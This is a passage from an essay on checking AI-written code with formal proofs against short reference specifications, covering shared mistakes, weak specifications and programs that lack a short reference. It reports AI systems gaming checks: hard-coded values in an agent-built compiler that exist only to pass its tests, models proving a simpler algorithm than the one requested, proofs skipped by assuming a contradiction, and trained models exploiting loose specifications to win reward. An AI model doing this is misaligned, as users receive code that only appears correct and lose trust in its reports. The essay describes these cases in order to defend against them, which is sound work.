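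Most of these failures were easy to fix. Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to one line in each of 139 broken proofs, which repaired 109 of them. However, the programs were mostly short, and the models were much weaker than those in the table above. The changes also did not alter the algorithm. A new algorithm usually needs a new invariant, which adding a name does not provide.

With a separate reference, the statement to prove stays the same through all of this. An agent can replace a broken proof with a new one, and a reader of the reference doesn't need to know. The proof also records the assumptions that the optimization relies on. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) observes that in ordinary languages such invariants are at best written down in comments, and that people soon lose track of them as a team grows.

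### Speed-ups and rewrites that only tests have checked

Most AI-written code has no proof of correctness, and people judge it by its tests. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile SQLite and PostgreSQL, and a Linux system compiled with it boots. According to de Moura, it also contains hard-coded values whose only purpose is to pass the test suite. He thinks random testing would probably have caught this, but that a program can adapt to any fixed way of testing.

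Someone who asks an AI system to speed up an existing program is in a better position, because the slow original can supply the right answer for any input. But someone still has to choose which inputs to test, and wrong programs passed their tests both in the matrix competition and among the GPU programs that Dirigo checked.

Code that trains machine-learning models is especially hard to compare with its slow original. Two correct versions round differently, and over thousands of training steps the differences can grow until the final models no longer match. If the tester compares only the final models' performance, a bug that does slight damage may look like ordinary variation. Comparing the two programs after a single step from the same starting point allows a much smaller tolerance.

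Existing code can serve as the reference for a rewrite even if it is long. Perhaps nobody has read all of a library that has run for 20 years, but its users know how it behaves. A proof that the rewrite matches it would let them switch without reading either version. The rewrite would also keep the original's bugs, including security holes, wherever the programming language defines what the faulty code does. The team would have to decide which bugs to fix and change the specification for those.

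### When the reference and the code share a mistake

Suppose a user asks for the median of a list, the value in the middle. The AI system writes this reference:

```python
def median(a):
    return sorted(a)[len(a) // 2]
```

Suppose an AI model is asked for a median function and writes a simple reference that sorts the list and, when the length is even, returns the upper of the two middle items. It then writes a fast version that finds the same item without sorting the whole list, and proves the two equivalent. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, both return 3. The usual definition gives 2.5, the mean of the two middle items. The proof is sound, but it cannot reveal the mistake because both programs contain it. If the same model writes the tests, the expected answer in them will probably be 3 as well.

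This could easily have happened with push–relabel. Two models independently chose the textbook reading, and the proof exposed the conflict only because experts had written the specification. If either model had also written the reference, it would probably have used the textbook reading there too, and the proof would have succeeded.

An agent can also build on its own misunderstanding. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025) describes rare cases in which Claude made a conceptual mistake that caused no error message, wrote it into the comments and later relied on those comments. Models have improved much since then, but Lean still reports no error when a misunderstanding is logically consistent.

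The advantage of the reference over the fast code here is that a person can check it. Someone who knows what a median is can find the mistake above in one line. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes this as the verifier checking the answer while the human checks the question, and considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof. The advantage depends on the reference staying short, and agents don't always keep it short. In the Galois project, definitions made up more than 60% of the Lean code, and somebody would have had to audit them all to be certain of the result.

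It also helps if part of the specification comes from a source other than the model, such as a published standard (FIPS 203 for ML-KEM, for example) or an older program. Wesselink and colleagues have a person approve the specification before the proof begins. Their tools then lock the specification and every definition it uses, because an agent could otherwise weaken the specification by changing a definition without touching the specification's text. Feng and colleagues have the model write about ten example inputs and outputs along with the specification. A user who saw the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the answer 3 could object without reading any code.

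### Programs that have no short reference

zlib suits the method unusually well, because a public document defines its format. De Moura concedes that it is simpler than a database engine or a distributed system. For many products, the length of the code comes from the number of rules and not from optimization. A payroll program has to apply every tax rule, and a reference for it would have to contain them all. seL4 is an intermediate case, with an abstract specification more than half as long as its C code.

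A team can still write references for the parts of such a product where speed matters, like sorting, compression or matrix multiplication, and review the rest as usual. For larger components, de Moura proposes proving specific properties instead of writing a complete reference. For the database SQLite, he suggests proving that a crash during a write can't corrupt the data and that readers never see half of a change. These properties are short enough to read, but they don't cover behavior that nobody thought to list.

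### Satisfying the statement and missing the point

A reference specifies only a program's results, but users of optimized code also want speed. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes proved a simpler algorithm correct instead of the one requested. For example, union-find tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points to another, and following the pointers leads to the group's representative. The full algorithm shortens these chains whenever it follows them, but some models left that step out. The proof still succeeds because the results are the same, but lookups can take much longer. An AI judge detected the missing step, and the verifier did not.

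Speed is easy to measure on typical inputs. Memory use on hostile inputs is harder to measure, as lean-zip's archive reader showed, and timing leaks are harder still. De Moura therefore wants separate, lower-level proofs about timing and memory layout.

Some solutions pass the verifier without doing the required work. Dafny accepted 43 of Gemini 3 Flash's 77 solutions, but Zhao and colleagues' judge rejected 12 of those. Some used a simpler algorithm, and others used language features that let a programmer skip a proof, for instance by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. A script can search for such features, as Wesselink and colleagues' tools do.

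A weak specification is harder to guard against because a program that exploits it breaks no rule. Tan trained models to write Dafny programs, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted one. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit loose specifications. After Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models respond to the verifier's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This kind of training rewards models for exploiting any gap in the specification, so a gap that a human programmer would never think of using becomes likely to matter.

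Feng and colleagues look for such gaps before any proof begins by testing whether the specification accepts the expected answer for each of the model's examples and rejects every other answer. One draft specification for recognizing a rotated sorted list required only that *if* the program returns `True`, the list has this form. Random testing quickly showed that the specification accepted `False` for the list 1, 2, 3, so a program that always returns `False` would have passed.

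A flaw in the proof checker could also let a false proof through, so it helps that Lean has several independent checkers.
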